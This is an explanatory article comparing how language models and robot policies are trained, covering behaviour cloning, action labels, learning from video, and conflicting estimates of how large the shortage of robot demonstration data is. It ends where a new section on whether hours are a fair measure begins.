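# Why robots need human demonstrations that language models did not, and how this shapes data markets

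## What language models and robots learn from

In robot learning, a branch of robotics, developers use examples to train a model to control a machine, rather than writing out its movements by hand. Many of these examples are demonstrations, which are recordings of a person doing a task, made or processed so that a robot can learn to do it. Companies now pay people to fold laundry or unload trucks while cameras, sensor gloves or remote-controlled robot arms record them, and demand for the recordings has created a market.

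Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, got started without human demonstrations. Their developers gathered text that people had already written for other purposes. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the internet. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) points out that robotics has no equivalent stock of good public data. The reason lies in what a single training example has to contain in each case.

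### Predicting the next word

A language model learns by next-token prediction. Its developers show it the beginning of an existing text and train it to predict what comes next. For example, if each word in "She folded the towel in half and put it away" is one token, the model might be shown "She folded the towel in" and trained to predict "half". Real systems often split words into smaller pieces.

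| Text the model receives | Word it should predict |
|---|---|
| She | folded |
| She folded | the |
| She folded the | towel |
| She folded the towel | in |

Five more examples follow before the sentence runs out, so ten words yield nine examples.

At each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program looks up the probability of the token the writer used. Suppose that after "She folded the" the model gives "towel", the writer's next word, a probability of 0.02. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that number, about 3.9. At a probability of 0.5, the penalty would have been about 0.7. The program then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the penalty smaller. Other words, such as "letter", would also have been reasonable here. Over billions of sentences, the probabilities come to resemble the way people write.

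This method is a form of self-supervised learning, which needs no human annotation. According to Stack Overflow's *How self-supervised learning revolutionized natural language processing and gen AI* (2025), it is attractive because the raw data already contains the correct answers. If each word is a token, a thousand-word article of any kind gives 999 examples of predicting the next word, and the only added cost is computing.

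### A single moment of a towel fold

In robotics, a policy is the trained model that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. One well-documented policy is $\pi_0$, which the company Physical Intelligence trained to fold towels and shirts, clear tables and assemble boxes. In *$\pi_0$* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024), one training example is one timestep, a single instant from a recording.

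Picture a robot with two six-jointed arms at a table. It has pinched two corners of a towel and is about to bring them over to the far edge. On a robot like this, the training example for that instant holds:

- three camera images, one from a fixed camera and one from each wrist
- the instruction, for instance "fold the towel"
- the current position of the robot's joints, as 14 numbers (six joint angles for each arm, plus the opening of each gripper)
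- the next 50 movements, each of them 14 numbers again

The policy receives the images, the instruction and the joint positions. The 50 movements are the action label, the part of a training example that records which movement the robot or the demonstrator made at that moment. Here the label contains 700 numbers. For dexterous work such as laundry folding, $\pi_0$ runs at up to 50 movements a second, so at full speed the label covers one second of folding. Researchers call a run of movements like this an action chunk. According to *CAST* (2025), a paper on getting robots to follow instructions, predicting a chunk instead of one movement at a time makes it easier to produce motion that is consistent from one instant to the next and reduces the build-up of small errors.

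Hugging Face's *LeRobotDataset v3.0*, the documentation for a widely used format for storing robot data, describes a table with a row for each instant and columns for the robot's state, the action and the time. The format keeps camera frames in separate video files and task descriptions in their own list. The sample command records five attempts at "Grab the black cube". A person moves one small arm, the leader, and a second arm, the follower, copies it in front of a camera running at 30 frames a second. The values in the action column come from the person moving the leader arm, which is wired to the computer.

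Ten seconds of such a recording give about 300 rows, each of which can serve as a training example. An hour at 50 movements a second gives 180,000. One recording therefore yields many examples, much as a piece of text does, although the counts overstate how much there is to learn from an hour, since one instant of a fold looks very like the next. Robot data differs from text in how it came to exist.

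### Copying the demonstrator

The standard way to train on such examples is behaviour cloning: training a policy to predict the action that a demonstrator took in each recorded situation. As Potter describes it, the model receives the robot's state and the camera's view at some point in the recording, predicts the next joint angles, and the training program compares the prediction with what actually happened. In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that minimises

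$$-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_t, \ell)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot sensed at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction, and $a_t$ is the movement in the recording.

Human demonstrations are appealing because people can show things that they cannot specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which almost anyone can demonstrate but few people could write down as a rule.

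Movements are harder to predict than words in one respect. A language model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of tokens, so it can put some probability on "towel" and some on "letter". Joint angles are continuous, and simple versions of behaviour cloning output a single best guess. If half the demonstrators fold the left edge over the right and the other half do the reverse, averaging the two makes the hands meet in the middle. *Primary-Fine Decoupling for Action Generation in Robotic Imitation* (2026) describes this known weakness of behaviour cloning as a tendency to underfit behaviour that has several valid forms. Black and colleagues address it with flow matching. During training, they mix the recorded chunk with random noise, and the model learns which way to push the noisy version to get back to a real one. When the robot runs, the model starts from pure noise and produces a chunk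 in ten steps. Different starting noise can lead to different folds, each of which a person might have made.

$\pi_0$ is also a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. VLAs are usually built on a model trained on web images and text, so they start with some ability to recognize a towel and interpret the word "fold". The developers of $\pi_0$ used PaliGemma, a model with 3 billion parameters, and added 300 million more for producing movements. They found that $\pi_0$ followed spoken-style commands much more accurately than a version without the web training. They acknowledge that the other version was also far smaller (470 million parameters in all), so the training may not explain the whole difference. The result still fits the obvious guess that web data helps a robot interpret instructions, though such data offers much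 less help with how to move the wrists.

Copying has a second known weakness. Training scores the policy on situations that the demonstrator got into, but the robot has to act in situations of its own making. It grips the towel a centimetre too far in, the cloth hangs differently from anything in the recordings, the next movement is a bit worse, and so on. Low error in training does not guarantee that the robot will finish the task, as *Physical AI* notes. How bad this gets is a matter of some dispute. An older line of theory holds that the shortfall can grow with the square of the number of steps in the task. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that when training uses the logarithmic penalty above, and the policy applies the same parameters at every step, the growth is at most linear for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same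 situation. In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer tasks did no extra harm. (The demonstrators there were trained programs and not people, who are less consistent.)

Black and colleagues argue that a policy trained only on clean, skilful demonstrations never learns to recover from mistakes, because its training data contains almost none. So a robot developer needs recordings of people folding a towel well and of people fumbling it and then correcting the mistake.

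### Where the label comes from

Language models, like robots, learn by imitating people. If the next word replaces $a_t$ in the formula above, and the text so far replaces $o_t$ and $\ell$, the formula becomes the penalty from the towel sentence. Foster and colleagues formally describe next-token prediction as behaviour cloning with the logarithmic penalty. The situation is the prompt plus every word so far, the action is the next word, and its effect is to add that word to the end of the text. On this view, a language model is a policy, a web page is a demonstration, and whoever wrote the page was a demonstrator, almost always without knowing it.

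Writing produces its own action labels. In 2022, OpenAI researchers who were trying to train a model from video wrote that in language "'action labels' are simply the next words in a sentence". Each word is both an action the writer took and part of the context for the next word. Folding a towel leaves no such record. Even if someone films it, the video provides only observations, without labels for the actions.

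Text is a complete enough record for pretraining because it includes every value that a language model has to learn to produce. A blog post doesn't preserve the sentences its author deleted, the book they consulted or their keystrokes, but the model only has to output text. A robot has to produce movements of its joints, so its training data has to include those movements or something from which developers can work them out.

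Another difficulty is that a movement, unlike a typed word, is specific to an embodiment, meaning the particular body, joints, hands and sensors of a robot or a person. The robots behind $\pi_0$ ranged from a single arm that takes 7 numbers per movement to a pair of arms on a wheeled base that takes 17, and Black and colleagues had to pad the shorter lists with zeros so that one model could learn from all of them. None of those lists describes a human hand, so someone would have to translate even a perfect record of a person's finger joints into movements for a robot's body.

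OpenAI's work on the computer game Minecraft shows how much missing action data matters, even without a physical body. The internet holds a vast amount of video of people playing the game, but it shows the screen and not the keys the players pressed. OpenAI paid contractors to play while a program logged their keypresses and mouse movements, used this small dataset to train a model that predicts those actions from video, and ran the model on online footage. This produced 70,000 hours of video with predicted labels, enough to train a policy that could chop down trees and build a crafting table. The labeling model had an easier task than the policy because it could use footage from after each moment as well as before. Minecraft was also easier than robotics because the player and the policy used the same keyboard and mouse, so there was no difference in embodiment.

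*Video PreTraining (VPT)* lists robotics among the fields where public data lacks the labels needed for this kind of training, and this has not changed much. *Multi-View Latent Action Pretraining for Cross-Embodiment Robot Learning from Videos* (2026) defines its problem in terms of two datasets, a small one with action labels and a much larger one with only video.

Language models and robot models both learn from human demonstrations. The language demonstrations already existed when developers needed them, but someone usually has to make demonstrations of physical work.

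### The demonstrations that language models do use

Language models also learn from demonstrations that somebody ordered and paid for, but developers use these in the later of two training stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses a large, broad dataset. The second, post-training, uses a smaller dataset for a given purpose.

The historical case is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 was good at continuing text but not very good at doing what people asked. When asked to write a short story in French about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more instructions for writing stories. This is a reasonable way to continue a web page, since such instructions often come in lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made the model more useful. It hired about 40 contractors,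 who wrote good answers to around 13,000 training prompts, and then trained GPT-3 to predict those answers token by token, exactly as in pretraining. The paper calls the answers demonstrations, in the same sense as in robotics.

Evaluators preferred the model trained on these demonstrations to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt. A further round of training, on the contractors' rankings of different answers, improved the model again. Based on the average lengths that Ouyang and colleagues report, the written answers come to only about 0.6 million tokens, or about one for every 480,000 tokens in GPT-3's pretraining. Including the prompts that contractors wrote brings the total to around 6 million, which is an overestimate because the researchers built some of the examples by reusing a single instruction. Training the largest model on the demonstrations took about 0.13%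 of the computing used to train GPT-3. AI companies have since bought much more material of this kind, from specialists as well as general contractors, but they still add it to models already trained on a large part of the internet.

$\pi_0$ has the same two stages, and its developers say they modelled the recipe on language models. The post-training datasets for particular tasks, which correspond to the contractors' answers, ranged from 5 hours of recordings to 100 or more. Pretraining differed because, apart from the web data used to train PaliGemma, it relied on robot data. Black and colleagues used more than 10,000 hours of it, nearly all from their own robots. About 9% of the training mixture came from open datasets, which other laboratories had made by recording people operating robots.

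## What text and video on the internet leave out

Robot developers would have much less reason to pay for recordings if they could train on the video already online. A cooking video might show someone making an omelette by cracking three eggs into a bowl, beating them with a whisk, pouring them into a hot pan and folding the result onto a plate. The internet holds a vast amount of footage like this, and a person who has never made an omelette can learn from it. A robot would need a good deal of information that neither the video nor a written recipe contains.

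### What the omelette video lacks

The recipe instruction "Beat the eggs until smooth" gives the result but none of the movements. Yilun Du, whose team trains robot models on video, says in Harvard's *New kind of AI model gives robots a visual imagination* that "language contains little direct information about how the physical world behaves."

Footage shows movements but lacks action labels, which are hard to work out afterwards. A viewer can see the wrist turning, but a flat image leaves its distance from the camera uncertain, since a small bowl close up looks much like a large one further away. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley, said in The Robot Report's interview *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that pictures of people doing things don't reveal their detailed motions, and that getting from two dimensions to three is generally very hard.

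Text and video on the internet do not record force. A tap that cracks an egg looks almost the same as one slightly too weak to crack it until the shell breaks. *Do as I Do* (Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues, 2026), a project on turning ordinary video into robot motion, notes that a single camera makes it difficult even to tell whether a hand is touching an object or is only in front of it.

The cook's fingers also wrap around the whisk, so the handle or the rest of the hand hides some of them from the camera. Software can estimate where the hidden fingers are, with some error. For *EgoDex*, Hoque, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Apple instead recorded 829 hours of new first-person video with a headset that tracked every finger joint as people worked.

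Then there is the way people film and edit. A cooking channel cuts from the bowl to the cook's face and back to a finished omelette. The camera often stands across the counter, whereas a robot's cameras usually sit on its head or wrists. Joel Jang (2026), in *World Models and the Data Problem in Robotics*, writes that people in web video usually appear from a third-person view, and that the useful handling of objects is scattered among talking heads and landscapes. (Jang is a researcher at Nvidia who co-led one of the video-based robot projects described below.)

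Paliwal and colleagues measured how much footage this rules out. They sampled 2,000 ten-second clips from 100DOH, a collection of online video that its makers had already filtered for hands interacting with objects, and checked how many were usable for reconstructing a hand at work.

| Outcome | Clips |
|---|---|
| No meaningful handling of an object | 1,813 |
| Hand or object outside the frame | 41 |
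| No activity, or activity that runs across a cut | 29 |
| Too much camera motion | 14 |
| Software could not build the object's 3D shape | 10 |
| Other problems | 10 |
| Usable | 83 |

Better software might recover the clips lost to camera motion and shape-building, but that would raise the yield only from about 4% to 5%. Online video that nobody has filtered for hands at work would presumably yield much less. The low yield need not rule out the idea, because even a very small share of the internet's video could be a lot of footage. But the 83 surviving clips still have all the other gaps.

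Finally, the cook's movements depend on having human hands. Jang gives the example of picking up a credit card from a flat table. A person slides a fingertip under the edge and pinches. A robot with a two-fingered gripper would do better to push the card to the edge of the table and clamp it from the side. The robot would have the same trouble with a thin spatula lying on the cook's counter, and even a perfect record of her finger joints would only teach it a method it can't use.

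### How much depends on touch

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks argues that training humanoid robots largely on video of people working will fail, if only because video doesn't record touch. He criticizes companies such as Figure and Tesla, which had said they would train their robots this way. Brooks built humanoid robots at MIT and later founded Rethink Robotics, which sold them to factories.

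Brooks argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models, which seem to learn straight from raw data, each begin with a signal that engineers already knew how to capture. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs to understand speech. Cameras preserve what a viewer needs to make out a scene, and writing preserves words for later readers. But there is no established way to record the touch a cook feels in the fingertips, store it and play it back to someone else, so a learning system has nothing suitable to start from.

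Brooks argues that "collecting just visual data is not collecting the right data" because people rely heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 at each fingertip. In two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles with the one she eventually gets, and takes about four times as long.

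The match experiment supports this conclusion less strongly than it first appears to. The woman did light the match, though she had presumably had little practice at working with numb fingers. She also wasn't relying on vision alone, since she could still feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. The videos show that fingertip touch makes a fiddly task much faster and more reliable, but they don't show how well a machine could do after training without it.

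$\pi_0$ folds laundry with no touch sensors among its inputs, which is direct evidence that some tasks can be done without them. Brooks himself quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who explains that a robot handling towels and T-shirts can get by with opening and closing its hands, needs a precision of only one to three centimetres, and can see whether it has a good grip. By this reasoning, pouring beaten eggs looks manageable with cameras, but cracking eggs looks harder because the robot has to control a force that it can't see until the shell breaks.

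Brooks is right that video omits forces and touch, and the claim that cameras will not be enough is plausible for tasks such as lighting a match, but it is too strong for household work in general. It also explains less about the market for demonstrations than it might seem to, because developers pay for recordings of remotely controlled robots even though these contain only crude touch data. As Brooks says, the operators usually get little or no touch feedback either. Developers buy the recordings because they include action labels that match the robot's body. Jang agrees that video lacks forces and touch, but hopes that a model trained on a lot of video will need only a little touch data as well. He says this has yet to be demonstrated.

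### What robots do get from the web

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what a vision-language-action model (VLA) gains from web training with an instruction that an earlier VLA could carry out, "move coke can to Taylor Swift". The model could identify the singer's picture because of its web data, and it had learned to move a can from robot demonstrations. The same kind of model fails at "untie the shoelace" if nobody has demonstrated untying to it.

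A VLA might pick a whisk out of a drawer of utensils even if that whisk had never appeared in a robot recording, but it probably would not beat eggs with it unless its robot data included a similar motion. Ye and colleagues, who were promoting a rival design, attribute this limit to the still images and captions used in web training, which contain little information about how things move. They also found that VLAs given unfamiliar tasks often reached for an object and tried to grasp it, whatever the instruction.

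Video is an obvious place to look for the movements that still images leave out, and researchers have tried to extract them in three main ways.

### Inferring the actions between frames

OpenAI's approach to Minecraft, predicting players' actions from video, works when the people in the footage use the same controls as the model being trained. A cook in a video doesn't have a robot's joints, so no robot command is the correct label for her movements. Latent actions avoid this problem by using a short code for whatever changed between two frames, which the model learns without anyone defining it.

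Ye, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Action Pretraining from Videos*, developed a well-known version called LAPA. An encoder $E$ receives a frame $x_t$ and a slightly later one, and outputs a code $z$. A decoder $D$ receives only the first frame and the code, and has to reconstruct the later frame:

$$z = E(x_t, x_{t+H}), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+H} = D(x_t, z)$$

Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}_{t+H}$ as close as possible to the real later frame. The code comes from a small fixed vocabulary, so it can't hold a whole picture, and ideally it describes a change such as "the whisk moved left". The researchers then run the encoder over all the video and train a vision-language model to predict the code from the current frame and an instruction. This is behaviour cloning with the codes as action labels. A robot can't execute a code, so they finally replace the model's output layer and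 train it on a small set of robot recordings with true action labels.

One test of LAPA used Language Table, a simulation in which a robot pushes blocks around. LAPA trained on 181,000 unlabelled recordings and then on 1,000 labelled ones, and succeeded at 62% of familiar tasks. A model trained on only the 1,000 labelled recordings succeeded at 16%, and one that had true labels throughout reached 77%. The codes therefore gave most of the improvement that true labels gave. But the unlabelled recordings showed the same simulated robot. When LAPA trained on video of real robots and then moved to the simulation, it reached 34%, against 65% with true labels. A cooking video is even less like the robot's own situation.

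On a real arm, LAPA beat OpenVLA, a leading VLA of the time trained on 970,000 labelled demonstrations, by about 6 percentage points. Both models also trained on 150 labelled recordings for each of three tasks. A version of LAPA trained only on video of people handling objects did better than models trained on BridgeV2, a large robot dataset. In *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling*, Tharwat, Nasser and colleagues (2025) likewise found that pretraining on unlabelled video could beat pretraining on true robot actions, on a simulated benchmark and on a real robot. This may be partly because a single set of codes can cover many bodies, while true labels differ from robot to robot.

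The method has a weakness with the kind of video that people post. If the camera pans while the cook is whisking, the decoder has only the first frame and the code to work from, so training rewards the model for putting information about the pan in the code. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simplified linear version of the method that, if the background varies enough, the best solution always encodes some of this irrelevant change.

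A test of LAPA showed that its code contained a rough copy of the later frame, not just the movement between frames. The test used pairs of frames in which two different-looking robots make the same movement. The encoder received a first frame with one robot and a later frame with the other, and the decoder had to continue from the first frame. If the code had held only the movement, the decoder would have drawn the first robot in its new position. Instead, it drew something close to the second robot.

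Lee and colleagues show why several remedies help. One is to compare frames using features from a vision model that focuses on the objects being handled, rather than raw pixels. Another is to add a few true action labels, which requires the developer to make more recordings. *Segment to Focus* (2026) seeks cleaner codes without using true labels when learning the codes, though the standard pipeline it starts from still ends with a small labelled set to translate codes into movements. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) uses more varied footage, with no common body across the videos, and finds that the codes mostly describe changes at positions relative to the camera. A separate controller could still translate known actions into those codes well enough for simple planning.

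Fine-grained tasks remain difficult to learn from video. According to the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), methods that estimate actions from video are typically not accurate enough for imitation learning of these tasks, and latent action models need real-world data before their output suits a physical robot. More recent work, such as *WALA Learning Executable Latent Actions from Action-Labeled Demonstrations and Action-Free Videos* (2026), combines labelled demonstrations with unlabelled video.

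### Building a policy on a video generator

Models that generate video have already learned a good deal about how things move. Given a picture of the cook holding a whisk over a bowl, they can produce a plausible next few seconds. Several groups now use such a model as the base of a policy, in place of a model trained on images and text. The policy predicts what the scene should look like next and works out which movements would bring it about:

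$$p(\text{video}, \text{actions} \mid \text{past}) = p(\text{video} \mid \text{past}) \times p(\text{actions} \mid \text{past}, \text{video})$$

The "past" here includes the instruction and the robot's joint positions. Web video can help with the first factor, but the second is specific to a robot's body, and learning it requires robot data.

Nvidia's DreamZero (Ye et al., 2026) starts from Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion parameters. The researchers trained it further on about 500 hours of people operating a two-armed robot by remote control in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. One network predicts both the video and the robot's movements, 1.6 seconds at a time. After the robot moves, real camera frames replace the predicted ones so that errors in the video don't build up.

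The team tested DreamZero in new places with new objects, scoring how much of each task the robot completed. On ten kinds of task that the training data had covered, DreamZero averaged 62.2%. The best VLA scored 27.4%, although it had trained on thousands of hours from other robots before receiving the same 500 hours. On ten tasks absent from DreamZero's robot data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, DreamZero scored 39.5% and the best VLA scored 16.3%.

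The most informative comparison is with VLAs whose only robot training was the same 500 hours DreamZero had. They scored close to zero. In a smaller test on easy tasks, a VLA as large as DreamZero still scored zero, while DreamZero scored 50%. This is fairly good evidence that web video teaches a robot something about movement that web images and text do not.

Partial-progress scores overstate how well the robot performs, though. In a separate test on a single-armed robot, DreamZero got through 49% of the steps in unfamiliar tasks on average but finished only 22.5% of its attempts. Jang, who helped lead the project, describes its performance on new tasks as the "AI Slop" phase, meaning the robot tries the right motion but doesn't carry it out accurately or reliably. Ye and colleagues also list work that needs sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key, as a weakness, but they cite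 another group's promising results at millimetre tolerances with a similar kind of model. If those results hold up widely, they would count against the strong reading of Brooks.

DreamZero can also learn from video of people without action labels. When the researchers added 12 minutes of human video, the average score on nine unfamiliar tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%, though with standard errors of 7.6 and 10.4 points, that gain could be partly luck. The team filmed the video from a first-person view, with eight demonstrations of each of the nine test tasks. The result is therefore better evidence that robots can learn from made-to-order video without action labels than that they can learn from YouTube.

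*mimic-video* (2025) takes a similar approach but leaves the video model unchanged and trains only a separate decoder to recover the motor commands. The startup Rhoda AI is trying to commercialize the idea. According to The Robot Report's *Rhoda AI exits stealth with $450M to train robots from video* (2026), the company pretrains on hundreds of millions of videos, then on a smaller amount of robot data, and says a new task often takes as little as ten hours of teleoperation. The figures in RoboPapers' *Causal Video Models Are Data-Efficient Robot Policy Learners*, a podcast episode with the team, are hundreds of years of video for pretraining and as little as 20 hours of data for a new task. Rhoda's evidence from industry is a factory trial in which its robot processed components in under two minutes per cycle without human help. It is hard to say how much the video pretraining contributed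 to that result without a failure rate or a comparison with another system on the same job.

### Reconstructing the hands

*Do as I Do* tackles the missing labels head-on. Paliwal and colleagues reconstruct the hand and the object in three dimensions, then look for movements with which a robot hand could do the same thing. For the part of the omelette video where the cook is whisking, the steps would be:

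1. Vision models outline her hand and the whisk in each frame, estimate depth and build a 3D model of the whisk.
2. One program tracks her hand. Another keeps the whisk's shape fixed and proposes 25 possible positions for it in every frame, then picks from those that agree with one another and with the image.
3. The hand's size sets the scale, and the software moves the whisk to the matching distance from the camera.
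4. A first round of retargeting, which converts human hand motion into joint movements for a robot hand, lines up the robot's fingertips with hers. It ignores forces, so the robot's fingers may pass through the handle or fail to hold it.
5. A physics simulator tries out variations on that motion, 1,024 at a time, and keeps improving the ones in which the whisk and hand stay closest to the reconstruction.

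The last step searches for one workable motion, rather than training a policy through trial and reward as reinforcement learning would. It also partly solves the problem of touch. The search can't recover how hard the cook gripped the whisk, but it must find a grip that holds in the simulator. The researchers add small random pushes so that the search doesn't end with a whisk balanced on two fingertips. They also hold the object still at the start while the robot hand gets a proper grip, which alone raised the success rate from 25% to 66%.

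With all the improvements, the method succeeded on 71% of 655 reconstructed clips. It reached 81% on cleaner recordings from a motion-capture studio, so imperfect reconstruction seems to lower the success rate, but not by much. To count as a success, the object had to stay within 10 centimetres of its intended path on average, and within about 29 degrees of its intended angle. This standard is lenient, because a whisk 10 centimetres off could miss the bowl.

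Paliwal and colleagues' method uses no robot demonstrations, unlike methods based on latent actions or video generators. It produced 500 motions that people had checked, 53% of them from internet video. The team replayed ten of them, including whisking and pouring, on a real pair of robot arms with human-like hands, at roughly half speed and after lining up the starting positions by hand. They did not train a policy on the 500 motions, so it is still unknown how much a robot would learn from them, or how they compare with the same number of teleoperated demonstrations.

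The method also assumes rigid objects, and it reconstructs only the hand and the object it holds. It could recover the motion of the whisk, but not the bowl or the eggs.

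## How large the shortage of robot data is

Ordinary web video leaves out so much that developers fall back on recordings made for robots, and they have far less of this data than language models had text. The Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg made the best-known estimate of the shortfall, 100,000 years, in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), an editorial for the journal *Science Robotics*.

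### Where the 100,000 years come from

The figure is the time a person would need to read everything a large language model trains on, without stopping to sleep. In The Investor's Podcast's *THE REAL ROBOTICS TIMELINE W/ KEN GOLDBERG* (2025), Goldberg gave the reading speed as 238 words a minute and credited the idea to Kevin Black, the first-named author of the $\pi_0$ paper. The sum is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\text{words of training text}}{238 \times 60 \times 8{,}766}$$

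where 8,766 is the number of hours in a year. Working backwards, 100,000 years is about 876 million hours, in which this reader would get through 12.5 trillion words. At 1.3 tokens per word, a common rule of thumb, that comes to about 16 trillion tokens. Potter says the biggest models now train on tens of trillions, so the estimate is about right, or a little low. (The editorial counts images as well as text, while in interviews Goldberg mentions only text, so it is hard to be more exact.)

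How long it would take a person to read a language model's training text depends heavily on the model. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens would take 16 million hours, or about 1,800 years without breaks. At the same pace, all the good, accessible text, which the research group Epoch AI put at around 300 trillion tokens in 2024, would take 1.8 million years. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) assumes a reading speed of 300 words a minute and a model with "trillions" of tokens, and gets 100 million hours, or 20,000 years. Reading around the clock would take only 11,400 years, so the paper presumably assumes about 14 hours of reading a day.

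In teleoperation, a person moves a robot by remote control while a computer records it. Goldberg put the largest dataset collected this way at about one year of data, which fits the 10,000 hours behind $\pi_0$. In a UC Berkeley News interview that The Robot Report published, he said that eight hours of this work gives only eight more hours of data. According to the editorial, at current rates it would take 100,000 years for a robot to have a ChatGPT-sized dataset. But he said on the podcast that he was "sort of exaggerating to make a point" with this figure, and that there are ways to speed things up.

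### What developers have collected

Developers have since collected data much faster. The largest collections that companies had announced in hours by early December 2026 hold about a million hours each. Dyna Robotics, a startup, announced in August 2026 that it had trained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of egocentric video, meaning first-person video from a camera worn on the head or chest. NVIDIA has an internal collection of the same size, called Human-1M, and released a tenth of it in November, according to *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O'Shei, 2026). The Chinese retailer JD.com wants ten million hours within two years and may enlist up to 600,000 people, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026). If all 600,000 took part, each would need to contribute only about 17 hours.

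Other collections differ in kind as well as size. *DreamDojo* (2026), which trains a model to predict the results of actions, also uses egocentric video. Xiaomi (2026) relied mostly on handheld grippers, which a person operates with no robot present. 易 (2026) reported in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* that NVIDIA mixed three kinds of data for GR00T 2, its newest robot model. Paxton (2026) reported in *EgoSuite-Open100K from Lightwheel* that the data company Lightwheel has put 100,000 hours of egocentric video online. The website Live in the Future gives the size of Open X-Embodiment, which pools data from 21 research institutions, in episodes (single attempts at a task), not hours.

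The last column divides Goldberg's 876 million hours by the size of each collection.

| Date | Collection | Kind of data | Hours | Text is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Open X-Embodiment | 22 kinds of robot | about 1 million episodes | – |
| March 2024 | DROID | Teleoperation | 350 | 2.5 million |
| October 2024 | $\pi_0$ | Robot data, mostly the developer's own | over 10,000 | 88,000 |
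| November 2025 | GEN-0, from the startup Generalist | Handling of objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces | 270,000 | 3,200 |
| February 2026 | EgoScale | Egocentric video | 20,854 | 42,000 |
| February 2026 | DreamDojo | Egocentric video | 44,711 | 20,000 |
| July 2026 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 100,000 hours with handheld grippers, 7,200 on robots | 107,200 | 8,200 |
| August 2026 | DYNA-2 | Egocentric video | over 1 million | 880 |
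| September 2026 | EgoSuite-Open100K | Egocentric video | 100,000 | 8,800 |
| November 2026 | GR00T 2 | 403,000 hours of egocentric video, 10,000 with handheld grippers, 23,500 of teleoperation | 436,500 | 2,000 |
| November 2026 | Human-1M | Egocentric video with head and hand tracking | 1 million | 880 |
| Target for 2028 | JD.com | Video of people in real settings | 10 million | 88 |

The rows don't add up to a world total. NVIDIA probably drew on the same recordings for GR00T 2 and Human-1M, for instance.

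Between October 2024 and August 2026, the largest collection grew about a hundredfold. If that pace continued, robot developers would have 876 million hours sometime in 2029, sooner than Goldberg's constant rate implies. But most of the growth has come from recording people with no robot present. The teleoperated part of GR00T 2's data is only a little over twice what $\pi_0$ had two years earlier, and Goldberg's total is still 37,000 times larger than that part. His estimate is also for video combined with robot motion commands. By that standard, a million hours of egocentric video contains no robot data, although developers can convert hand tracking like Human-1M's into commands.

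Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, may have more video than anyone else. Its app, Index, pays people to film themselves doing chores and other work. According to 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026), Index had over 16 million clips when Figure launched it publicly in August, and had to process 30 minutes of new video every second. By October, the number of uploads had reached 37.5 million, 易 reported. At 30 minutes a second, Index would take in 43,200 hours a day, or a million hours in a little over three weeks. Its 44,000 weekly users could supply that much if each filmed for about seven hours a week. But 30 minutes a second could be a peak rate, and it includes video that Figure later discards as unusable.

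### Conflicting estimates of the total

Some estimates of the world's stock of robot data are smaller than these single collections. At a Shanghai trade fair in July 2026, BrainCo said that 500,000 hours of high-quality "embodied" data existed as of early 2026, and that training a general robot model takes at least 10 million hours. On those numbers the gap is 95%, though Gasgoo's *Embodied Intelligence Data, How Long Until Supply Is Sufficient?* (2026) repeats the claim that it is more than 99%.

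Maoqing Yao, a partner at the robot maker AgiBot, said at the same fair that physical AI has one twenty-thousandth as much data as language models. Gasgoo equates the training text of a leading language model with 10 billion hours of speech. One twenty-thousandth of that is 500,000 hours, so Yao and BrainCo may well have given the same estimate in different units.

A third figure comes from the venture capital firm Bessemer, which Peike Li cites as putting all usable robot-manipulation data at around 300,000 hours.

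The estimates conflict partly because they count different things. Bessemer's figure covers robot manipulation, whereas Dyna's million hours show people. BrainCo's figure is also for early 2026, before most of the large video collections became public. Recorded hours also differ from accepted hours, which have passed the buyer's or platform's quality check. Words such as "usable" and "high-quality" suggest some such check, but not how strict it was.

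Even so, BrainCo's total looks low. Generalist alone had announced 270,000 hours by then, and Ambi Robotics, a company Goldberg co-founded, had collected 22 years of data, or 193,000 hours, from robots sorting packages. If BrainCo's total included both, only 37,000 hours would be left for everyone else in the world. BrainCo may have left out package sorting as too narrow, which would be reasonable, but then a different definition of "high-quality" could also halve or double the total.

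Video already posted online would far exceed all these figures if it were all usable. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, or 307 million hours, and Li puts all internet video at about a billion hours. But Paliwal and colleagues could use only about 4% of the clips they sampled, and those clips came from a collection already filtered for hands at work. Four percent of YouTube would be about 12 million hours, and the usable share is presumably much lower.

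### Whether hours are a fair measure

Comparing an hour of reading with an hour of recording is odd in several ways, and they don't all push in the same direction.

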